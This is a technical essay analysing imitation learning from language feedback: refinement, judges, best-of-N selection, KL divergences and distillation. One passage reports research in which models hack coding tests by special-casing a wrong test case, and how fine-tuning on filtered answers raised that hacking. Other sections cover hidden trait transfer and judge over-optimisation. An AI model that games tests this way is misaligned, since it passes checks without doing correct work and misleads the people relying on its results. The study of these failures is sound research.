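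Model-written critiques have since become more useful. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model criticise the answers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which then revised them and learned from the revisions. In some runs, they replaced the critique with a single sentence telling Llama whether its answer was correct. Llama did worse on logic puzzles and competition mathematics when trained with this sentence than when trained with full critiques. This is a cleaner comparison than the InstructGPT runs because the critic changed while the refiner and the training method stayed the same.

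For summaries, Scheurer and colleagues added the steps one at a time and asked people to compare the results with the model's initial summaries:

| Method | Preferred to the initial summary | Fixed the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with a critique, one of five at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revision with a critique, best of five by the judge | 69.1% | 57.4% |

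Simply asking the model to improve its summary accounts for about half of the gain over a 50% win rate. The critique adds 4.5 points and the selection another 5.2. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so this test gives fairly weak evidence that critiques raise overall quality. Critiques clearly raise the chance that the revision fixes the problem the annotator named, from 31% to 50%, but only the refiners in the lower two rows were shown what that problem was. Human summaries addressed that problem 74% of the time, although people wrote these from scratch.

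The refiner also has to be capable enough to use a critique. If it ignores the critique, q is just the distribution of the model's own rewrites. In a simpler test, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of several sizes to delete up to three named words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 1.7% for the one-billion-parameter model.

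### The refiner's habits

If the student fits q exp(βR), it favors outputs with higher judge scores more than the refiner does, but among outputs with the same score it keeps the refiner's relative probabilities. The student should therefore inherit the refiner's habits in everything the judge ignores, such as answer length, phrasing, or the choice among several correct methods.

The code study offers some indirect support. The benchmark's own solutions, the human repairs and the ILF revisions were all correct programs, so they receive the same reward and the formula for p* gives them equal probability. Yet the student trained on the benchmark's solutions scored well below the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that these solutions were less like what CodeGen-Mono would write, since more of them had very high perplexity under the model before fine-tuning.

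The refiner also learned from repairs with as few edits as possible, so it will tend to return the faulty program with a line or two changed. In the example of the three lowest positive numbers, the revision kept the original sort and added a filter above it. The unit tests do not reward this style over a clean rewrite, but a student that trains on the passing revisions will still see many patched versions of its own mistakes and few fresh approaches.

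*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tests this more directly. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the test cases shown in the prompt was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which they call a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones, and had a language model and then a person check for remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They then removed the system prompt that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers under an ordinary prompt.

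On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. Training on the same answers with the encouraging prompt left in place lowered the rate. Since the answers were identical, the difference must come from training the model to produce them without the prompt that had elicited them.

The answers contained reasoning as well as code, and the reasoning is a likely explanation. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. The filter checked only the code, not the reasoning. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates, hacked less. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

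The procedure is close to ILF's. A model generates data with extra text in its prompt, a judge filters the results, and developers remove the extra text before fine-tuning. The main difference is that Azarbal and colleagues' prompt encouraged behaviour that their filter rejected, whereas an ILF critique encourages improvements that the judge rewards. ILF's examples also contained only finished summaries and programs. If the effect depends on reasoning in the training data, it could not have occurred in the 2023 experiments, but it could occur with a refiner that writes out its reasoning before each revision. Commenters on the post asked for a run that trained on the code alone, and Azarbal agreed that it would be informative. Without that run, the role of the reasoning remains a plausible guess.

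In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that does not mention the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction about the animal. They then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

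In one set of runs, the student was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the teacher had a preference for wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both, it reached 97.9%. But the effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small added matrix whose capacity depends on its rank. Under Qwen's default prompt, the share was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt also mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when tested without that prompt.

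Parts of ILF's set-up would favour such transfer. The code study's refiner and student started from the same model, and the student sees the same kind of prompt in training and in use. But number lists are an extreme case, because the filter removes every visible sign of the trait. It took 10,000 of them to pass on a preference, which depended on rank and prompt. ILF's student trains on the refiner's actual programs and summaries, where most of the refiner's habits are visible, so it can pick these up by ordinary imitation. The number experiments show that a stricter content filter may not remove every trait.

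### Keeping the correction

The remedy is to restore the importance weights, which is easier than the ILF papers suggest. Nobody can compute q(x1), the probability averaged over all drafts and critiques. But given a particular draft and critique, the refiner samples x1 from πψ(x1 | c, x0, f), which can be computed exactly, and importance sampling can use that probability instead. If the refiner can produce everything the target does, weighting each draw by p*(x1)/πψ(x1 | c, x0, f) gives the right average for any fixed x0 and f, and therefore also over many drafts and critiques. Chen and colleagues trained their own refiner, so they could have computed these probabilities. The normalising constant of p* is still unknown, but dividing by the sum of the weights removes it, as in ILF.

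Song and colleagues derive a correction of this kind, for a somewhat different goal. They want the student to earn the highest average reward when it answers from c alone. In their method the student acts as its own refiner, and the weight on a revision is

πθ(x1 | c) / πθ(x1 | c, x0, f)

This weight is the probability of giving the answer unaided divided by the probability of giving it with the critique in view. They show that the weighted rewards average to the student's unaided reward, and that training on them gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to change the student.

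In the example, if the refiner column gives the probabilities after a critique, the weights are 6 for A, 1.5 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.02 for D. The refiner produces D half the time, so D's weighted share is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, the same as if the student had answered without help. On average, the correction therefore removes everything the critique contributed. It also makes training noisier, since a hundred weighted revisions are equivalent to only about 24 of the student's own answers.

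The noise grows quickly with output length, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each token independently reduced the effective sample size by 3%, a 48-token summary would keep about 23% of it. For a 500-token answer, four million samples would give an effective sample size of about one.

Song and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Importance weighting made training unstable, even when they limited how far the weights could differ from 1. Training worked best without the correction, so their final method omits it and multiplies each revision's training signal by the revision's reward minus the average reward of the student's first answers. On the logic puzzles Knights and Knaves, the student's unaided accuracy reached 80%, compared with 37% for ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques. On the mathematics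 benchmark MATH500, the gain was much smaller, 55% against 53%.

They treat ILF's fine-tuning on successful revisions as a special case with a reward of 0 or 1 and nothing subtracted. It did worse than their final method in the same tests. They attribute this to the failed revisions, which have no effect on the student's training when their reward is zero. Subtracting an average from the reward gives failures a negative signal, so the student learns to avoid them.

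They conclude that the bias from leaving out the weights is mild compared with the noise from including them. Their ablations support this for accuracy, but accuracy cannot detect a bias between C and D because both count as correct. Their final method subtracts the base model's average reward of 0.25 from every score, which gives C and D the same signal of 0.75, but the student still sees D two and a half times as often as C.

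To measure this bias, a developer could train two students on equally rewarded revisions from refiners that prefer opposite styles, then count the styles in each student's answers. If the refiner's distribution sets the ratio, a student trained on the revisions in the example should answer D about five times for every two C answers. If the base model's preferences set the ratio, it should answer C nine times for every D.

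## Choosing the best refinement

If q is treated as constant, each revision's weight is its exp(βR) divided by the sum of exp(βR) over all N revisions for the prompt. A developer could train on all N revisions with these weights. Scheurer and colleagues instead let β grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the revision with the highest R.

### From soft weights to a single winner

Dividing the top and bottom of the winner's weight by its own exp(βR) gives

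weight of the winner = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−β(R_best − Rⱼ)))

where the sum runs over the other revisions. If revision j scores below the winner, its term shrinks to zero as β grows, so the winner's weight approaches 1. Five invented scores show how quickly this happens:

| Judge's score | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 20 | Weight at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
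| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Revisions that tie for the top score share the weight equally, and picking one of them at random has the same effect on average. The weighted loss therefore becomes best-of-N, which draws N samples and keeps the one with the highest score.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies soft best-of-N, the version with finite β, which draws N samples and picks one at random with probabilities equal to the weights above. ILF's weighted loss is the average loss over such picks, so ILF with a finite β would train the student to imitate soft best-of-N.

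If β were infinite and the judge gave graded scores with no ties, exp(βR) would put all of the target's probability on the single highest-scoring string, the collapse that Korbak and colleagues warned about. ILF avoids this only because it chooses among a few samples. Once β is infinite, the number of samples, N, determines how strongly training favours high scores.

In the four-output example, suppose that each of the N revisions comes from its own draft and critique, so that all are independent draws from the refiner column. Best-of-5 returns A only if all five draws are A, which has probability 0.1⁵. It returns A or B only if no draw is C or D, which has probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. C and D share the rest in the refiner's proportions:

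| Distribution | A (wrong) | B (partly right) | C (right, plain) | D (right, odd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refiner | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Refiner tilted at β = 2 | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.254 | 0.635 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.260 | 0.650 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.285 | 0.713 |

Best-of-2 comes close to the target from ILF's appendix at β = 2. At N = 5, nearly all the selected refinements are fully right.

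*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) makes the relation between N and β exact. Let p(x) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than x. The probability that best-of-N returns x is its original probability times p(x)^(N − 1), times a correction for ties and repeated samples that lies between 1 and N. Apart from the correction, this is a tilted distribution with reward log p(x) and β = N − 1.

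Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. This is a weakness when the judge is a language model whose scores aren't reliable to the second decimal place. But selection can make an output at most N times as likely as it was before, so ILF's best-of-5 can't raise a bad output's probability from 1% to more than 5%, however highly the judge scores it.

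Selecting by rank also makes best-of-N differ from the tilted target with the original reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two are roughly the same for long sequences if N grows exponentially with the length, so the result does not cover a fixed N of 5. For a developer who wants the tilted target, *ExpBoN* (2026) offers a selection rule that uses random noise and has an average reward that approaches the target's exponentially fast in N.

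### How far selection moves the distribution

A common formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-N from the distribution it samples:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the formula, let u be the share of samples that score lower than a given output. For a random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, u has density N uᴺ⁻¹, so selection multiplies an output's probability by that factor. The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm, log N + (N − 1) log u, over winners. Since log u averages −1/N over winners, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.81 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for N = 5 and 3.17 nats for N = 64.

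Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. They list the ILF summarisation paper among several that treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that no two samples are identical. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

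The gap is small when repeats are unlikely, and is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. For best-of-5 among summaries that each have a probability below one in 10,000, that bound is 0.004 nats, so the formula is accurate enough for summarisation. It fails in the four-output example, where it gives 0.81 but the true divergence of best-of-5 from the refiner is 0.34.

It can also fail for code, because unit tests give every passing program the same score. If a share w of the refiner's programs pass, keeping a random passing one moves the distribution by log(1/w). At a pass rate of 19%, the refiner's average in the code study, the shift is 1.66 nats, while the formula with N = 30 gives 2.43.

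The formula measures the distance from the distribution that supplies the samples, which in ILF is the refiner. Developers usually worry about the distance from the base model, since a large one suggests that the student may lose abilities. The two distances can differ greatly. In the example, the refiner is 1.86 nats from the base model before any selection, and best-of-5 selection increases this to 3.36 nats. Most of the 3.36 nats comes from D, which the base model produces 1% of the time and best-of-5 produces 71% of the time.

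The summarisation paper itself mixes up the two distances. One of its tables lists several models' distances from GPT-3 and includes 3.17 nats for best-of-64 sampling. But those 64 summaries came from text-davinci-001, so 3.17 nats bounds the distance from text-davinci-001, not from GPT-3.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N needs no training, but it requires N samples for every answer. Distillation trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would have selected. ILF does the same, except that the candidates come from a refiner that is given a critique.

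Selecting among several summaries at the time of use improved results in the summarisation experiments. Scheurer and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from text-davinci-001. Evaluators preferred these to human summaries 45.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for single summaries from the ILF student. Picking the best of 64 summaries from the ILF student raised this to 50.8%, so the refinements and the comparisons apparently provided different information. However, the combined system has to write 64 summaries to deliver one.

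Sessa and colleagues distil best-of-N by minimising a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL divergence, known as the Jeffreys divergence. The forward part is supervised fine-tuning on the winning samples, as in ILF. The reverse part scores the student's own samples by their estimated rank among the reference model's samples. On XSum, a news summarisation task, with N = 8, the combination reduced both divergences, while forward KL alone produced summaries of clearly lower rank.

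Best-of-N sampling takes a lot of compute when N is large, so one method repeats best-of-2 instead, sampling each time from a recent copy of the student. Three rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-8 if each round of distillation is perfect.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only reverse KL. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and plotted each run's reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. Half of the runs that no other run beat on both measures came from their method. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the winning samples did not achieve both high reward and a small KL divergence.

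That last result is a reason for concern about ILF, whose fitting step is this kind of fine-tuning. But it does not apply directly, because Amini and colleagues sampled candidates from the model they were training. Their goal was partly to stay close to the starting model, whereas ILF uses critiques to reach answers that the starting model seldom gives.

Later work has moved towards keeping best-of-N at inference and training the model for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one round of distillation makes the student only as good as best-of-N from the original model, and describes applying the training loss to the selected answer instead. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) similarly uses reinforcement learning to optimise the highest reward among k samples. A model trained this way can make varied and risky attempts because only the best one counts, whereas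 ILF's student has to get the answer right at the first attempt.

### One winner per critique

The best-of-5 figures above assume that each revision has its own draft and critique, but ILF uses one draft and one critique per prompt, and all N revisions respond to that critique. The weights add up to 1 within this group, so every critique contributes one training example, even if all its revisions are bad.

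The target in ILF's appendix instead sums over drafts and critiques before normalising. For a given prompt, a critique then counts in proportion to the average of exp(βR) over the revisions it leads to, so critiques that lead to good revisions count more.

Suppose that, in the example, 30% of critiques are useless and lead to A a third of the time and to B otherwise. The other 70% are good and lead to C or D in a ratio of two to five. Averaging over all critiques gives exactly the refiner column. At β = 2, the average of exp(βR) is 2.15 for a useless critique and 7.39 for a good one, so useless critiques should supply 11% of the target. At β = 10, they should supply 0.2%.

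ILF gives them 30%, and drawing more revisions does not help because the best response to a useless critique is still B. Across many drafts and critiques of this prompt, the student would train on B 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for best-of-5 over independent draws. Real critiques are rarely this clear-cut, so the error will usually be smaller.

The normalisation is correct between prompts, because ILF's objective weights every prompt equally. The error arises between different critiques of the same prompt. ILF collects only one critique per prompt, so a bad critique cannot be outweighed by a better one.

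The code study avoids the problem by discarding the 50 tasks that had no passing revision, but this biases the training set towards tasks that the refiner can repair. The summarisation study had no such threshold, so it kept the best-scoring revision for every post, whatever the score.

ILF would come closer to its target if it collected several critiques per prompt and chose among all the resulting revisions. The current summarisation judge cannot make that choice, because it scores each revision against the critique that prompted it, and scores for following different critiques are not comparable.

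### What the judge measures

In the theory, R(x1 | c) is the quality of an output for a given prompt, whereas the summarisation judge scores whether a revision incorporates the critique. Scheurer and colleagues argue that quality does not depend on the draft and the critique but is easier to assess with them in view. Their argument holds if the judge uses the critique as a hint about quality. But the judge is asked about compliance with the critique, and a revision that follows a wrong critique may not be a good one.

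Suppose a post says that the writer's brother is moving out, and an annotator misreads it and comments that the summary should mention the sister's move. A revision that follows the comment contains a false statement but deserves a "yes" to the judge's question, while one that correctly mentions the brother deserves a "no". If the refiner follows the comment half the time, a randomly chosen revision is wrong 50% of the time. Selecting the best of five amplifies the annotator's mistake, because the selected revision is wrong whenever at least one of the five follows the comment, which happens 97% of the time.

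A correct critique can mislead too, because it covers only part of what makes a summary good. Annotators had to name the single most important shortcoming, and 77% of their comments were about coverage, meaning information the summary left out. A revision can add the missing fact, introduce an error elsewhere, and still pass the judge's check.

Scheurer and colleagues tested several judges on 200 posts. For each post, a judge picked one of five revisions, and people then compared its choice with a randomly chosen revision:

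| Method of choosing | Win rate against a random choice |
|---|---|
| Similarity between revision and critique in an embedding space | 48.3% |
| Prompted model, average over five prompts (the method ILF used) | 56.0% |
| Reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons | 63.3% |
| Longest revision | 65.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of about three points. The embedding method, which had worked in the 2022 experiments, did no better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that it failed because many different annotators wrote the new critiques, whereas the researchers had written the earlier ones themselves. Individually, the five prompts scored between 50% and 58%, so averaging them mainly protects against choosing a bad one.

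A judge that ranked summaries exactly as people do would pick a revision that beats a random one 83% of the time if the random revision is a fresh sample, and 90% of the time if it is one of the same five. The 83% figure is the bound N/(N + 1) that Beirami and colleagues prove for best-of-N. The achievable win rate is lower because annotators agreed with each other on only 70% of comparisons. Even so, the 6-point gain of a 56% win rate over 50% is a small part of what is possible.

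The trained reward model did better than the prompted judge. Its question, whether the text is an excellent summary of the post, was closer to the one in the theory, but that may not be why it did better, since it had also learned from 5,000 comparisons and the prompted judge from none.

Choosing the longest refinement, without considering the post or the critique, beat the judge that ILF used by nine points, or roughly two standard errors. Length probably helped because the first summaries were short, averaging about 29 tokens against 41 for the human ones, and most critiques asked for more information. The evaluators may also like longer summaries. The 48-token limit kept this rule from doing harm, but without a limit the longest refinement would soon stop being the best.

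### Selecting the judge's mistakes

A judge's score combines true quality with error, so choosing the highest-scoring revision favours both high quality and errors that raise the score. Suppose five revisions all have a true quality of 0.5, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score then averages 0.62, or 0.73 with 64 revisions, although the quality is still 0.5. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the top revision's lead over the average score reflects higher quality. More samples then help, but quality rises by less than the scores do.

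Errors do more damage when a few bad outputs receive very high scores. Suppose that 1% of revisions are worthless but get a perfect score of 1, and that the judge scores all the others correctly, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best honest revision improves as N grows, but so does the chance that a worthless one wins:

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
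| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The judge's scores keep rising while the quality peaks near N = 10 and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which quality under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. In those experiments, combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. ILF's ensemble offers less protection because it gives five prompts to one model, whose blind spots can affect all five answers.

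The same pattern appears outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, with a verifier that scores candidate actions. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions that the verifier had overrated. The researchers also tried soft best-of-N with N fixed at 75 and four values of β, on 60 cases with ten repetitions each. No single β was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of verifier error, and they call the improvement from soft best-of-N modest. For ILF, this suggests that returning to a finite β would help only a little if the judge is systematically wrong.

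*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that a properly tuned best-of-N is statistically optimal when success is measured by win rate. It also constructs a case in which a judge gives the same top score to a small set of outputs, only some of which are good. No selection method can use the scores to tell the good outputs from the bad ones, so any method can lose a large amount of true reward. On this view, the remedy is a better judge or a suitable N rather than a different selection rule.

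Unit tests are much more reliable than a prompted model for judging refinements, but they can also be wrong. The faulty program for the three lowest positive numbers would pass any tests whose lists contain no zeros or negative numbers, and drawing up to thirty revisions per task makes such a program more likely to appear.

With N = 5 and a cap on length, the summarisation study was probably still in the range where selection helps, though the team tested no other N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the reward model's calibration on its highest-scoring outputs, the ones selection uses, and requires developers to verify the result against independent ground truth. In ILF, that would mean having people rate the selected refinements at several values of N and stopping where those ratings stop rising, even if the judge's scores keep rising.

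## Fitting the model to the chosen refinements

After selection, ILF has one refinement for each prompt. Fine-tuning on these refinements minimises the forward KL divergence from the distribution q that they came from, which is the refiner's output distribution after selection. The student is a network of a fixed size and cannot represent every distribution, so training looks for the closest one it can represent, a step that mathematicians call a projection:

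minimise over θ: E_c [ KL(q(· | c), πθ(· | c)) ]

Because forward KL pushes the student to cover everything in the data, a limited student may also produce things that are not in it.

Suppose half the refinements for a coding task call a variable `nums` and half call it `xs`, and each program uses its name in two places. A student that cannot connect the second use to the first minimizes forward KL by picking each name half the time in both places. Half its programs then mix the names and crash, although every training example ran. Under reverse KL the same student would always use one name, because mixed programs have zero probability under q and producing them would make the divergence infinite. Language models have no trouble with variable names, but the same failure can happen with any longer-range connection that a student cannot track.

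### Averaging over critiques

The direction of the divergence also affects how the student combines different critiques. For a given prompt, each critique gives the refiner a different output distribution and so acts as a separate teacher. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) study a student that minimises its average divergence from several teachers. The best student is the weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' distributions under forward KL, and their weighted geometric mean under reverse KL. The geometric mean raises each teacher's probabilities to the power of that teacher's weight, multiplies them, and rescales the result.

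To see the difference, take a prompt with one right and one wrong answer:

| Critiques | P(right), forward KL | P(right), reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30% are excellent (refiner right 99.9% of the time), 70% are vague (50%) | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 70% are good (90%), 30% are misleading (0.1%) | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Vague critiques dilute the ordinary average but barely affect the geometric mean. Misleading critiques are much worse for the geometric mean, because one probability near zero makes the whole product small. Di and colleagues prove that both effects occur in general. ILF's annotators sometimes make mistakes, and forward KL limits the damage from their bad critiques but wastes some of the value of very good ones.

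### Learning only from good examples

Since fine-tuning uses only the selected refinements, the student learns that an answer is bad only because good answers take probability away from it.

In the coding example from the first section, the refinement is the faulty program plus one line that removes non-positive numbers. Training on it raises the probability of the shared lines as well as the new one. The correction happens only at the point where the programs diverge, where the student becomes more likely to write the filter and less likely to go straight to the sort. The loss gives this position no more weight than any other, which may be one reason why Song and colleagues did better when failed revisions counted against the student.

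### The refiner's prefixes

During training, the student learns to predict each token of the refinement given the refinement's own earlier tokens. In use, it predicts each token given the earlier tokens it generated itself. If it makes an odd choice early on, it has to continue from a text unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose the student has a 1% chance per token of leaving familiar text and, in the worst case, never recovers. On average, about 10 tokens of a 48-token summary are then outside familiar text, compared with 0.5 if each mistake affected only one token. For a 500-token answer, the averages are about 400 and 5.

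A close fit limits this effect. The KL divergence over whole outputs is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the refiner's prefixes. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event under the student differs from its probability under q by at most √(KL/2). With a divergence of 0.001 nats per position, this bound is about 0.15 for a 48-token summary and 0.5 for a 500-token answer.

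Such a fit requires a student that can represent q and enough data to find it. The student in the code study had 78 examples. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that when a student cannot represent its teacher, ordinary next-token training can produce an error, measured in Hellinger distance, that exceeds the best available student's by a factor that grows with the length of the output.

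The classic remedy is DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). The learner acts, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. ILF gets part of this benefit when the refiner makes light edits. Up to the first edit, the refinement matches the draft, so the student trains on a prefix it wrote itself and learns what to write at the point where it went wrong. After that, the prefixes come from the refiner. The summarisation experiments don't get this benefit because a different model wrote the drafts.

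### Why a better refiner helps

Forward KL makes up for some of these weaknesses because a small step towards the refinements raises the student's average reward, provided the refinements earn more reward on average than the student's own answers.

Let π be the student and q the distribution it imitates, both over whole outputs for one prompt. A small step changes the probability of each output by δ(x), and these changes sum to zero. A natural-gradient step chooses the changes that lower the loss most for a given movement of the distribution, measured by KL divergence. With forward KL, it minimises

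−Σₓ [ q(x)/π(x) ] δ(x) + (1/2η) Σₓ δ(x)²/π(x)

The first sum is the change in the loss, −Σ q log π, for small δ. The second is approximately 1/η times the KL divergence between the new student and the old one, and η sets the step size. Setting the derivative to zero, and adding the constant that keeps the changes summing to zero, gives

δ(x) = η [ q(x) − π(x) ]

The student therefore moves in a straight line towards q. Multiplying by R(x) and summing over outputs gives

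change in average reward = η ( E_q[R] − E_π[R] )

plus terms of order η², which are negligible for small steps.

In the four-output example, the refiner's average reward is 0.80 and the base model's is 0.25, a difference of 0.55, so the student's average reward rises by 0.55η. With η = 0.1, the student's probabilities become A 0.55, B 0.29, C 0.10 and D 0.06, and its average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.305. Best-of-5 selection over independent refinements increases the difference from 0.55 to 0.75.

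The proof does not use the judge, so it holds for any quality, including ones nobody measures. If R gave 1 to every answer that is not in the odd style, the base model would score 0.99 and the refiner 0.50, and the same step would lower the score by 0.49η. The student's score on any quality moves toward the refiner's average, whether that is higher or lower.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves this result for language models, provided that the distribution of prefixes stays fixed during the step and the student can move in the direction q − π. The main text states the second condition in log-probabilities, but that version can hold only if student and teacher are already identical, because averaging it over the student's outputs gives −KL(π, q) on one side and zero on the other. The proof uses the difference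 in probabilities instead, which avoids this problem.

### When a better teacher lowers reward

Repeating the calculation with reverse KL, KL(π, q), gives

δ(x) = −η π(x) [ log(π(x)/q(x)) − KL(π, q) ]

change in average reward = −η Cov_π( R, log(π/q) )

The covariance, taken over the student's own outputs, measures whether the outputs the student produces more often than the teacher tend to have high reward. If they do, the step lowers the student's reward, even if the teacher's average reward is higher.

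Agrawal and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers. The teacher gives the excellent answer far more often than the student does, which makes it better on average. But it almost never gives the mediocre answer, which the student gives nearly half the time, and it gives the bad answer somewhat more often than the student. Reverse KL treats the student's many mediocre answers as the main error. It removes them quickly, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, because the student already gives that one often. The last two columns show the student after one natural-gradient step with η = 0.1:

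| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After forward-KL step | After reverse-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.410 | 0.386 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.515 | 0.552 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.280 | 0.256 |

Both steps make the bad answer more likely, since the teacher gives it more often than the student does. The excellent answer gets about 63% of the probability taken from the mediocre one with forward KL, and 20% with reverse KL.

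If training continues until the student matches the teacher, both methods end at the teacher's reward of 0.325. Under forward KL, the student passes through ordinary averages of the two distributions, and its reward rises steadily. Under reverse KL, it passes through geometric means, and its reward falls to about 0.23 before recovering. It does not return to 0.275 until the teacher's weight in the mean reaches about 0.8. The counterexample therefore matters most when training stops early or the teacher keeps changing.

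The guarantee also depends on the natural gradient, which ordinary fine-tuning does not use. An ordinary gradient step on the same three answers, with one adjustable score per answer, lowers the average reward by 0.052η under forward KL too. So for ILF, the result gives good reason to expect improvement from better refinements, but it does not guarantee that every update helps.

Agrawal and colleagues overgeneralise when they summarise their result as showing that distillation with f-divergences does not guarantee improvement. The f-divergences are a broad family of measures that includes forward KL, and for forward KL the paper's general formula reduces to the reward gap.

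### Critiques without revisions

Several methods from 2026 use critiques without asking the model to write a revision. The student answers the prompt and receives feedback on its answer. A copy of the model, which differs only in having the feedback in its prompt, acts as the teacher. It reads the answer and computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities on its own answer towards the teacher's. This is on-policy self-distillation, in which Nicolicioiu and colleagues found a loss of variety.

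Agrawal and colleagues compare their own method, DistIL, with two earlier ones, SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) and OPSD (Zhao and colleagues, 2026):

| Method | Who writes the training text | Divergence | Do later mismatches affect earlier tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | Refiner, with the critique in view | Forward KL | No |
| SDPO | Student, from the prompt alone | Reverse KL | No |
| OPSD | Student, from the prompt alone | Jensen–Shannon | No |
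| DistIL | Student, from the prompt alone | Forward cross-entropy | Yes |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. In the three-answer case, a natural-gradient step on this divergence also lowers reward, but by only 0.017η, compared with 0.194η for reverse KL.

DistIL differs from SDPO and OPSD in two ways. It uses forward cross-entropy at each of the student's prefixes, so it can learn from a teacher that supplies only samples, such as a person. It also lowers the probability of tokens that lead to later disagreement between the student and the teacher.

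To justify the second change, Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem. The student first chooses a, b or c, and only b earns a reward. After a, the student cannot match the teacher. Methods that compare tokens one at a time leave each first choice with probability 1/3, so the average reward is 1/3. The full gradient makes the student less likely to choose a, which raises the probability of b to 2/5. The teacher chooses b only 1/3 of the time, so this gain does not come from imitating a better teacher. If only a earned a reward, the full gradient would lower the average reward from 1/3 to 1/5. The example proves that the two gradients can lead to different policies, but it does not show which is usually better.

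The experiments covered undergraduate science questions, coding problems and hard mathematics. In the mathematics experiments, the team trained on 738 problems, including some that a base model had failed 512 times, and used correct solutions as the feedback. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, at each method's best checkpoint:

| Method | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Olmo3-7B | AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B |
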